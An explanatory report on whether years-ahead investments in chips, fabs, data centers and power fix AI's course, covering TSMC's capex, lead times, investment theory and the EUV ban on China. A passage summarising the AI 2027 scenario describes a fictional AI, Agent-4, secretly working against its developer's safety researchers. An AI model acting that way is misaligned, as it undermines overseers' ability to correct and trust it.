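# Compute and energy commitments made years ahead, and whether they fix the course of AI

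## What is committed years ahead, and what it would mean for that to fix AI's course

Developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised chips, often tens of thousands at a time, in data centers that can draw more than a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. "Compute" is the field's term for this computing power. Most of the infrastructure takes years to build, so companies choose factories, sites and power supplies long before anyone has designed the models that will use them. Governments rule on permits and exports on a similar schedule.

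By February 2026, AI developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centers, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare. The report describes the spending as a bet that computing power will remain important. Do such decisions fix AI's course, or do the people who later choose what to train and release still set it?

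A commitment here means a decision to build or buy that costs money to withdraw from. Press releases and letters of intent do not meet this definition, so announcements alone cannot do much to fix AI's course. An announced total does not show how much of it is committed.

### From chip factory to released model

The chain begins with a chip factory, or fab. TSMC is a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced chips. Its board and managers decide how much capacity to add and when, but they depend on ASML, the Dutch company that supplies much of the equipment, and on the governments that grant permits and subsidies.

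To make AI chips, Nvidia, the largest designer, needs silicon wafers from a fab, fast memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit. Dean expected memory and packaging to limit production through 2027. Wafers were plentiful, since AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's two leading production lines in 2023, and he expected them to run short only after 2027. The managers who decide on a memory line in South Korea therefore help determine how many AI chips exist two years later.

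Cloud and technology companies buy the chips and build the data centers. They often rent the computing power to other companies, as Microsoft and Oracle do to OpenAI and Amazon does to Anthropic. A utility or a plant developer must agree to supply the electricity, a grid operator must agree to the connection, and in many places a local council or a state regulator must approve the site.

A training run, the computation that produces or improves a model, can begin only after this. The AI developer's managers and researchers decide on the run and on how to divide their compute between training, experiments and serving customers. Release comes last, and the company's leadership usually decides on it after safety tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop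 biological weapons.

These last decisions work on a much shorter clock than the earlier ones. Dean reckons that OpenAI's main effort of 2024 to train a next-generation model came to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for four months. For the earlier links, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published a set of estimates in September 2025:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute by one AI lab | Lead time in years |
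|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Constructing a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Constructing a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

Each dollar figure is the level of a lab's spending on compute at which that constraint starts to bind. For example, $300 billion is the level of demand at which existing factories no longer suffice, not the price of a factory.

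Lead time is generally the time from deciding on a project to using what it produces. For its own purpose, Epoch AI defines it as the time between planning a project to build a new AI model and deploying the model, and admits that the start and end points are vague. For a fab, it measures from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay to somewhere between the first chips, many of which may be defective, and production at full capacity.

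Each estimate rests on a handful of examples. Google Cloud takes reservations for rented chips between six hours and three days ahead. ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, and installing them and bringing the line up to a good yield brings a fab upgrade to about two years. A new fab takes around three years to construct, judging by TSMC's plant in Arizona, and permits and preparation account for the rest of the estimate. For the biggest data centers, the authors leaned towards the fast end because builders can work on several buildings at once. Meta's Hyperion data center, which the company expects in late 2029 or 2030, will have taken four to five years, while xAI's Colossus took 122 days. Both are well outside the table's range. The table therefore gives only a rough order of magnitude for each link, and the authors' forecast that lengthening lead times will slow the growth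 of compute is rough for the same reason.

Even so, lead times vary widely. A model that needs only rented chips could start training next week, while one that needs chips from a fab that nobody has decided to build by October 2026 could not appear before late 2030 or 2031.

### The strong claim, the weak claim and the rival view

The strong form of the claim is that investment decisions settle what AI can do, when it can do it, and who controls it. The argument is that more compute produces more capable models in a fairly regular way, and that competing companies will use whatever compute they have. If one company declines to train a model that the hardware permits, a competitor will train something like it a few months later, so refusing changes only who trains the model and when. On this view, someone who knew how many chips were on order would know most of what there was to know about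 the next few years of AI.

Few people defend in full the view that these commitments fix AI's course, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's place in AI, comes close. It argues that the amount of compute a country or continent controls "increasingly determines" whether it can build advanced AI, deploy it widely, capture the economic gains and keep its leverage over others. It then compares two futures, one on Europe's present path and one with a far larger industrial build-out. The comparison treats investment as the choice and everything else as a consequence of it.

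In the weak form of the claim, investment decisions limit the total compute available and determine how it is distributed, but people still make choices within those limits. Nobody can train a model that needs more compute than exists, and some companies and countries start with much more than others.

Dean's forecast shows how much the weak claim leaves open. He projects that the compute available to the leading AI company will grow 40-fold by December 2027. A factor of ten comes from growth in the world's stock of AI chips. The remaining factor of about four comes from the company taking a larger share of that stock, and contracts can change those shares after the chips are built. He also expects the leading company to use its compute differently, raising research experiments from 4% of the total in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027 and halving the share that goes to training runs. Dean labels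 these figures for how compute is used a best guess, and they depend on the scenario in *AI 2027*. The projected shift in shares of the chip stock has firmer support. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their compute faster than the industry, though it cautions that the data are too thin to establish a stable trend. It also reports that most AI compute is outside the leading labs, which leaves a large pool that could be redirected.

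On the rival view, training and release decisions matter most, and hardware is a background condition, like a hospital's electricity supply. Developers can use the same data center to train a dangerous model or test one for safety, and to support a cautious or reckless release. Bengio and colleagues add a technical reason to focus on these later decisions: capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. The number of chips a company has is a poor guide to how well it will use these techniques.

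That argument has a gap because the later techniques also use compute, some of them a great deal, so the ceiling still applies to them. The disagreement between the rival view and the strong claim depends instead on how soon someone with comparable hardware would do what the first company declined to do. If that would take three months, one company's restraint causes a three-month delay. If the others would also hold back, or if no one else has the hardware, a single decision about training could matter for years.

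### Why gradual progress raises the question

If AI had arrived in one leap, people would study the decisions made just before it, and few would ask about turbine orders. When progress is gradual, it is harder to single out a decisive moment. Each model improves somewhat on the last, and several companies release similar ones within months of each other. Any five years include hundreds of decisions about training and release, most of them small and soon overtaken. The decisions that stand out are commitments to factories, sites and power, each with a date, a signature and a price in the billions. This can make them look like the real turning points.

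A highly visible decision can change little, and many small choices in one direction can outweigh a large one. Investment is also more gradual than the headline sums suggest. Epoch AI argues that no sensible investor would scale up compute a thousandfold at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Instead, investors will increase it in tenfold steps, look at the results, and treat each step as a "decision point" on whether to continue. The term can be applied more widely, to any moment when someone could choose otherwise and the choice would change what follows. A board that approves what a contract already requires has no decision point, because it could not choose otherwise.

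The best-known scenario of AI's near future, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025), does have a dramatic moment. By October 2027, safety researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, have found signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. The story leaks to the press, the government steps in, and a joint Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials takes charge. The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The scenario has two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and another in which the race goes on.

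So the course of the world depends on ten votes about one model that the company has already built and is using. The amount of hardware is the same whichever way the vote goes. The scenario takes this amount from Dean's forecast, in which the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) Dean describes his sections on the production and distribution of compute as "relatively informed and independent" of the scenario, so the growth of compute is an assumption that the story does not alter. Compute changes hands only after the vote to slow down, when the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry, to sell most of the trailing American companies' compute to OpenBrain. This raises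 OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

A scenario is an argued guess, so the position of the fork in AI 2027 is mainly evidence of what its writers believe. It also reflects the order in which they worked, since they wrote the race ending first and then added a more hopeful branch. Compute still matters within the story. DeepCent advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute, and the size of that gap determines how long the committee can pause OpenBrain's work before DeepCent catches up. The committee members are free to vote either way, but earlier decisions about hardware largely determine what they give up with either choice. This is close to the weak claim, except that the government then uses the Defense Production Act to redistribute compute within weeks.

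Taking compute as given is reasonable over so short a span. On Epoch AI's estimates, a fab begun in April 2025 would open in 2029 or 2030, after the main events of the story. The assumption fails over ten years, the horizon the same team has since adopted. In its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal so that superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds, arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the team, spoke of stretching development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, in Axios' *First look* (2026). A decade is long enough for two generations of new fabs, so a slowdown of that length would also have to cover decisions about factories and sites, or else allow a growing stock of chips that either side could turn to forbidden uses.

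### Why companies commit before they know

Companies are building data centers without waiting to see what they will be worth in five years. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) sets out the standard economic treatment of whether to invest now or wait. In most large investments, the firm cannot get its money back, but it can delay the decision. Pindyck (1990) had already concluded in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a firm that invests today gives up the chance to wait for news, and should count that lost option as part of the cost. The rule in business textbooks, to invest whenever expected worth exceeds cost, leaves the option out.

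Take a plant that costs $10 billion. Once built it will be worth either $30 billion or $4 billion, with equal odds, and in a year the company will learn which. Money a year away counts for 10% less than money now, in the sense that one divides it by 1.1. For simplicity, the plant's worth counts from the day of building. In billions of dollars:

Build now: ½ × 30 + ½ × 4 − 10 = 7

Wait a year, and build only if the news is good: ½ × (30 − 10) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 9.1

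Waiting is better than building now by about $2.1 billion, because it lets the company avoid the bad case, in which it pays $10 billion for something worth $4 billion. Building now still looks like a good investment and would pass the textbook rule.

Now suppose that a competitor will take the whole market if the company waits. Waiting is then worth nothing, so the company should build at once for an expected gain of 7, despite an even chance of losing 6. More generally, building now has the higher expected value if the chance of losing the market during the year is above 23%. Pindyck allows for such cases, and gives the example of a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

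Companies that build AI infrastructure plainly feel this pressure. The consultancy McKinsey says they risk stranding assets if they overinvest and falling behind if they underinvest. Fear of falling behind can make them invest too early. *Real Options, Preemption, and the Dynamics of Industry Investments* models an industry with two firms, in which the first investment comes earlier than would be best for society, and with more risk, because each firm tries to get in ahead of the other. When units of capacity in the model are costly and large relative to the market, the early entrant does not keep its advantage, and both firms end up active. A company may therefore rush to invest to avoid a setback that would have been temporary.

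Firms also have a reason to go ahead that has nothing to do with competitors. Waiting helps only if they can learn what they need to know without building. In a paper that uses nuclear plants of the 1980s as its example, Pindyck singles out uncertainty about how much time, effort and material a project will need, which a firm can resolve only by proceeding with the project. Some of the uncertainty about AI seems to be of this kind. Someone has to build the larger cluster and train on it to find out what the larger model can do, which is a reason to build in steps.

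If the bad news arrives after the company has built the plant, the $10 billion is gone whatever the company does next. It therefore compares the $4 billion it can still earn with what a buyer would pay, and if there is no buyer it runs the plant. This is how a commitment binds people who would no longer make it. A good resale market weakens this effect. If someone would pay $8 billion for the plant after a year of bad news, building now is worth about $8.6 billion, and the advantage of waiting nearly disappears. Pindyck notes that only steelmakers can use a steel plant, and they will not want it when steel is doing badly, while computers have many possible users and still resell for well below their purchase price. AI chips probably fall somewhere between the two, since many firms could use them but a slump in AI would hit all of those firms together.

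### Four questions to ask of any commitment

The theory and the competing claims point to the same facts, and four questions bring them out, whether the case is a chip factory, a turbine order or a paused training run:

- When did someone decide, and when did the decision take effect?
- What would withdrawal cost?
- Who else could use the asset?
- What stayed open afterwards?

The gap between decision and effect is how far ahead a choice would have had to be made to make a difference. Five years is longer than most governments last, and longer than the time between OpenAI's models GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023).

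Two companies can each announce a gigawatt of capacity and be bound to very different degrees, because the cost of withdrawing depends on the contract. A buyer with a slot reservation, which is a paid claim on a future place in a manufacturer's queue, may lose only a deposit by walking away. A buyer with a take-or-pay contract owes the money for the agreed capacity even if it uses none of it.

Asking whether an asset has other possible users separates how much compute exists from who holds it, which the strong claim combines. When a second company can take over a data center, the first owner can leave without much loss and the chips keep running, so the decision to build has fixed how much compute the world has but not who holds it. An asset that suits only one user is harder for its owner to leave, but its capacity may go unused if that owner fails.

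Evidence for the strong claim would be a case in which the investment left later managers and officials no decisions about capability, timing or control, so that they only carried out what their predecessors had signed. Cases where people did choose afterwards, but from options the hardware had narrowed, would support the weak claim. The rival view would be better supported than either claim if a company with all its chips installed and paid for declined to train or release a model, and no competitor filled the gap.

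## TSMC's spending on chip factories, 2021 to 2026

TSMC spends tens of billions of dollars a year on buildings and equipment. This capital expenditure, or capex, strongly affects how many AI chips the world can make a few years later, because most designers of advanced chips depend on TSMC's factories. Between 2021 and 2026, TSMC raised capex sharply, held it down for two years and then doubled it.

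In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 15 January, chief financial officer Wendell Huang reported capital spending of $29.8 billion for 2024 and $40.9 billion for 2025. He also gave totals of $101 billion for the past three years and $167 billion for the past five. These figures imply about $30 billion for 2023 and about $66 billion for 2021 and 2022 together.

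TSMC's spending on chip factories jumped in 2021. It had spent $62 billion over the three years to 2021, or about $21 billion a year, according to the Taipei Times (2022). In 2021 and 2022 it averaged $33 billion a year. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, attributes the rise to the pandemic chip shortages and a belief in 5G phones. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* describes his view that spending was basically flat after 2021, with declines in both 2023 and 2024. TSMC budgeted $40 billion to $44 billion for 2022 but probably spent less. Spending the full budget would have left at most $26 billion of the two-year total of $66 billion for 2021, which would mean a sharp rise in 2022 instead of flat spending.

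Huang first set the 2026 budget at $52 billion to $56 billion. In April he said spending would be at the high end of that range, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). In July he raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and on 15 October he left it unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The new midpoint is about 60% of what TSMC spent in the previous three years combined. Huang expects TSMC to spend more in 2026 to 2028 than it did in 2023 to 2025, but in July he declined an analyst's request for a three-year figure.

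### The delay between spending and supply

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in January, in remarks reproduced by Stratechery, that the new spending would not relieve the current shortage because a fab takes two to three years to build. The 2026 budget would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, so TSMC was spending to increase supply in 2028 and 2029. Epoch AI's longer estimate also includes time for permits and preparation.

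The same delay, applied to earlier years, gives a rough calendar:

| Year of spending | Capex in billions of dollars | When most of the added supply arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | about 66 for both years | 2023 to 2025 |
| 2023 | about 30 | 2025 and 2026 |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 2026 and 2027 |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 2027 and 2028 |
| 2026 | 60 to 64 (budget) | 2028 and 2029 |

TSMC's limited spending in 2023 and 2024 therefore affects chip supply from 2025 to 2027, most of all in 2026, when the spending of both years should be reaching full effect. If TSMC had responded to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 by starting more fabs in 2023, they would have opened in 2025 or 2026.

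The calendar is approximate, because some of each year's money buys machines for existing buildings, where they can start production sooner. It also understates the restraint, because flat spending buys less new capacity with each generation of manufacturing process. Huang said that equipping a factory for a given monthly output of wafers costs substantially more with the 2-nanometer process than with the older 3-nanometer one.

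Developing a new process takes even longer. Wei said in July that TSMC now needs five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, the successor to its 2-nanometer process, build the capacity and bring it to high volume. TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028, so by his figures the work began between 2021 and 2023.

### Thompson's argument that TSMC is a brake

Thompson argues that TSMC's caution has held back the whole AI industry. In late 2025, the big cloud companies told investors that demand for AI computing exceeded what they could supply. Wei had asked them whether electricity was the obstacle, and they answered that they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that the bottleneck was silicon from TSMC. Thompson attributes this shortage to TSMC's flat capex in earlier years. He calls Wei and TSMC "the brakes" on a build-out that OpenAI's chief executive,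 Sam Altman, was pushing to speed up.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a February 2026 finding that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. TSMC's capital spending rose by only about a third between 2023 and 2025.

Thompson does not think TSMC acted foolishly, because fabs account for nearly all of a chip manufacturer's costs, and those costs stay the same if orders fail to come. But he argues that TSMC's caution moves the risk to its customers. TSMC pays for idle fabs if it builds too much, while the cloud companies lose sales if it builds too little. Thompson thinks these lost sales could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, though they are harder to see because no one goes bankrupt from them.

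Asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "very nervous" about it, and that careless investment on this scale would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months questioning customers and the cloud companies that buy from them, and had checked the cloud companies' finances. In July he said he discounts customers' forecasts because, although each customer tells him the truth as its chief executive sees it, chief executives are paid to be aggressive, and "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC's staff also check the progress of AI data centers, down to the racks, to make sure that chips will not end up in storage.

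Thompson's explanation that TSMC "didn't buy the hype" leaves out TSMC's business outside AI. Dean estimates that AI chips were a tiny part of the company's leading-edge production in 2023, and Wei said that demand outside AI reached its low point only in 2025. A TSMC manager in 2023 therefore had reason to hold back on spending even if he believed everything AI companies told him.

Thompson's argument about incentives is stronger, because TSMC could wait with little fear that a competitor would take its market. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, during the shortage. TSMC attributes the increase to lower costs and fuller use of its fabs. Its capex has also grown only slightly faster than its sales. It was about 33% of revenue in 2024 and 2025, and would be about 35% in 2026 if TSMC meets its sales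 forecast.

Thompson concludes that only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC take on more risk. Switching to either company would also be slow. Wei said in January that designers need two or three years to make full use of an advanced process, and another one or two to reach volume production. On that schedule, a company that turned to Intel that month would get its chips in quantity between 2029 and 2031.

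### How computing power grew while spending stayed flat

Fab spending does not determine the supply of AI compute in any simple way, because supply has grown much faster than TSMC's production capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Over the same period, TSMC's capacity grew by mid-single-digit percentages a year, according to The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State*. At these rates, the computing power sold each quarter grows about sixfold in two years, while capacity grows by perhaps a tenth.

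Epoch AI estimates that growth was faster in 2023, at roughly 6 times a year, when Nvidia's H100 chip went on sale in volume. Its earlier estimate, of 3.3 times a year since 2022, includes that surge and measures all available computing capacity, while the newer one measures each quarter's additions. The slowdown after 2023 fits Thompson's argument, but some slowdown was likely anyway after such rapid growth from a small base.

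Part of the growth came from TSMC giving AI a larger share of its wafers. By 2025, AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in training and running models, made up a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue. High-performance computing, a wider category that includes them, rose from 58% of revenue in 2025 to 66% in the second quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 29% to 22%. By Wei's timing, the spending of 2021 and 2022 became capacity between 2023 and 2025, so the AI boom of those years relied partly on fabs that TSMC had planned with phones and pandemic shortages in mind.

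TSMC has also been converting equipment in Taiwan from its 5-nanometer process to its newer 3-nanometer one, and it balances work across its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines. According to its *2024 Annual Report*, processes at 7 nanometers and below accounted for 69% of wafer revenue in 2024, up from 58% in 2023. Their share reached 74% in 2025. Some of that rise comes from higher prices for newer wafers, so their share of the number of wafers has probably changed less.

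Better chip designs account for much of the remaining growth in computing power. Nvidia's Blackwell generation has largely replaced the H100 and H200, and one Blackwell chip, the B300, now accounts for most of the computing power that Nvidia sells, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an estimate that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second quarter, while their total computing power doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter.

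A rough calculation separates the effect of design from that of extra production. In January TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, or a factor of about 1.57 a year. If computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, each dollar that designers pay TSMC must buy about 1.6 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier. On these figures, growth in designers' spending at TSMC and growth in computing power per dollar contribute about equally. The result is only indicative because the calculation combines a five-year forecast with two years of estimates, and Wei has since said that AI revenue will grow faster than the forecast.

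Epoch AI's measure adds up the operations per second in each chip's specifications, and Epoch AI cautions that real performance can differ. A new index of capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, this capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power on the usual measure grew 2.6 times.

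TSMC's restraint slowed the growth of AI compute without stopping it, and a forecast of supply based only on its capex would have been badly wrong. But TSMC cannot keep shifting wafers to AI indefinitely. Phone makers still want wafers, and AI agents have raised demand for ordinary processors, which are made on the same advanced lines. Wei called capacity "very tight" in January. As the spare capacity runs out, supply will depend more on new fabs and better designs.

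### Packaging and memory

Thompson's argument also assumes that more wafers would have meant more AI chips, which is doubtful for 2025. In March 2026 Venkat Somala of Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not logic dies (the processors cut from TSMC's wafers). TSMC attaches this memory to the processor with a packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), and the processor cannot go into a data center until this is done.

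This changes the argument but doesn't clear TSMC, which also does the packaging. Huang said that TSMC used to spend less than 10% of its capex on advanced packaging. It now spends 10% to 20% on packaging, testing and making masks (the stencils for printing circuits) combined. Spending more on packaging in 2023 might have increased the supply of AI chips in 2025 more than building another wafer fab would have.

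In July Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing method, EMIB-T, because chips packaged elsewhere still need wafers that TSMC can sell. Wafers were also short by then. Wei described the gap between demand and supply as "so big", and TSMC was adding 3-nanometer fabs in three countries. Wafers may have become a tighter limit in 2026 than in 2025, as the timing of TSMC's spending suggests, but the companies asking TSMC for more silicon are poor judges of which shortage is worst.

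TSMC does not control the supply of memory, and the memory shortage has also raised the prices of phones and computers. Dean expected the shortage to last through 2027, and in mid-2026 there was little sign that it would end sooner. Wei joked in July that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin, which would be hard to sustain if buyers could find enough memory elsewhere.

### New fabs in Taiwan and Arizona, and talks about Texas

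Most of the new capacity will be in Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 wafer and packaging fabs over the next several years. One in Tainan should begin 3-nanometer mass production in the first half of 2027, and TSMC plans another there for the first half of 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports these dates from Wei's October briefing and his forecast that 2-nanometer capacity will more than double in 2027. He counted nearly 20 fab projects worldwide.

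TSMC's first Arizona fab reached high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024. The company has finished the building for the second fab and expects mass production there in the third quarter of 2027. The third fab will contribute from 2028 at the earliest, according to the Taiwanese business journalist 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. In January, TSMC was applying for permits for a fourth fab and a packaging plant. Most chips made in Arizona will go to Taiwan for packaging until Arizona has its own CoWoS lines, which The Daily Upside expects by 2029.

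In July Wei announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, which brought the planned total to $265 billion. When analysts asked for a timetable, he said that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and on customers. TSMC is committed to the fabs already under construction, but much of the rest of the spending has only been announced.

TSMC's plans for Texas are at an earlier stage. In early October, *TSMC mulls multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, described a campus of several fabs costing at least $20 billion each. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the investment depends on Congress extending a tax credit that expires at the end of 2026. On 15 October Wei confirmed that TSMC had sent teams to Texas. He was also discussing whether TSMC could use Terafab, the chip factory that Elon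 Musk is developing there, but insisted that TSMC would have to run any such fab. *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Musk has offered only to sublet part of the space. Even if TSMC decided on a new Texas fab before the end of 2026, the fab would produce its first chips in late 2028 or 2029, based on Wei's figure for construction time.

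### The four questions

TSMC's directors approve its spending in instalments. They approved about $9.4 billion in February 2024 and about $17.1 billion in February 2025. Managers also revise their plans within a year, as they did with the 2026 budget. The effects of each decision come two to three years later, when the directors can no longer change them.

The further a project has gone, the more it costs TSMC to withdraw. Before construction, TSMC can postpone a fab for little more than the price of the land and planning, and it still has that option for much of its Arizona project. By the time it has installed the machines, it has spent $20 billion or more and must bear that cost whether or not orders arrive. A decision not to build isn't a commitment in this sense, because it leaves nothing to withdraw from. But TSMC's restraint in 2023 and 2024 still limited its customers as firmly as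 a signed contract would have, because by the time they wanted the missing fabs, no amount of money could have produced them within a year.

Many other companies could use the fabs. TSMC made 11,878 products for 522 customers in 2024, and it can move machines between processes. If AI demand collapsed, phone and computer makers could take some of the wafers, though probably not all of them and not at the same price. This flexibility makes a fab a safer investment than its cost suggests, but it also means that a new fab does not guarantee more AI chips.

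After the fabs were built, TSMC and its customers still had to decide how to divide the wafers between AI accelerators, ordinary processors and phone chips. Chip designers decided how much computing power to get from each wafer, and buyers decided which AI developers could use it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. TSMC's decisions did not determine what those companies would train or release, but they did limit how quickly anyone could change the world's total AI compute. A government that wanted many more AI chips in 2027 would have to take wafers, memory and packaging from other products, but it could still change the supply in 2029 by influencing fabs that TSMC has yet to begin.

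## The ban on selling EUV machines to China

Governments can also affect the supply of chips before anyone builds a fab, by deciding who may buy the machines it needs. In 2019 the Netherlands, under pressure from the United States, withheld permission for ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to a Chinese company, and no customer in China has ever received one.

The ban is the closest thing to a test of the strong claim, that investment in hardware determines what AI can do, when, and who controls it. A government cut off an input with a long lead time, and there have been seven years to observe the effects. If the claim is right, Chinese AI should have fallen far behind and stayed there.

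### What an EUV machine does

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest line it can print depends on the wavelength of the light:

finest line ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k covers the rest of the process, cannot go below 0.25 and is around 0.3 in good practice. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers. The best of them, known as immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to reach an aperture of 1.35, and so print lines of about 43 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and a standard EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33 prints lines of about 12. (Names such as "7-nanometer process" are labels for generations of technology and do not match the width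 of any line.)

A fab can print finer features with a DUV machine by splitting a circuit layer across several exposures. An immersion DUV machine prints 28-nanometer-class features in a single exposure and can reach the 7-nanometer class with several, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026). Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the one before, so costs rise and more chips fail.

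EUV light is hard to produce and to steer. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes machines of up to 180 tons that fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second and focus the resulting light with mirrors that take the German company Carl Zeiss months to make. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001 and spent billions of euros before the technology produced commercial chips in 2019. No other company has brought EUV machines to commercial production, so TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy them from ASML, at about $250 million each, to make the most advanced chips.

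### From one licence to a wide set of controls

The Dutch government at first agreed to the sale, giving ASML a licence in 2018 for a $150 million machine, Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020) report in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. According to press reports, the customer was SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US rules could require a licence for a foreign product if American components made up more than 25% of its value, but one source said a Commerce Department audit had found that the EUV machine was below that threshold.

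The United States could therefore only try to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale. Officials from the two countries held at least four rounds of talks, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in June 2019. The licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July, at the White House, Rutte received a copy of an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology, and soon afterwards his government decided not to renew the licence. The US ambassador later confirmed the pressure, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) attributes the block to US rules of 2019, but according to Alper and colleagues, the United States had no such rule to use and the Dutch government made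 the decision.

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed far wider controls on both advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. They also covered some DUV machines, with the aim, according to Reuters, of keeping China at least a generation behind. Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment followed in January 2024, and by April the US government was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing machines that Chinese fabs already owned.

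American policy on AI chips was less steady. Nvidia kept selling the H20, a weakened chip it had designed to comply with the rules, in China until new controls stopped those sales too. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the company's market share, "In China, we have now dropped to zero," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

### What Chinese fabs make without EUV

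Chinese fabs make substantial numbers of 7-nanometer-class chips with DUV machines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does from comparable processes. JP Morgan estimates that Huawei's Ascend AI chip takes about eight months to go from the start of a wafer to a finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Repeated exposures probably contribute to both the lower yield and the longer production time.

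Shipments of Huawei's Ascend chips, China's best-known AI chips, are a misleading measure of Chinese manufacturing before 2026. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, SemiAnalysis estimated shipments of about 507,000 in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. But Huawei had also stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC made for it, getting around export controls. Even if every chip shipped in those two years contained two dies, as Huawei's 910C does, they would have used only about 2.6 million. The stockpile could therefore have supplied nearly all Ascend chips until the end of 2025.

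Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That figure includes inventory and relies on the company's own yield estimates. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aims for 500,000 chips in 2026. It needs wafers from the same SMIC lines as Huawei's AI and smartphone chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

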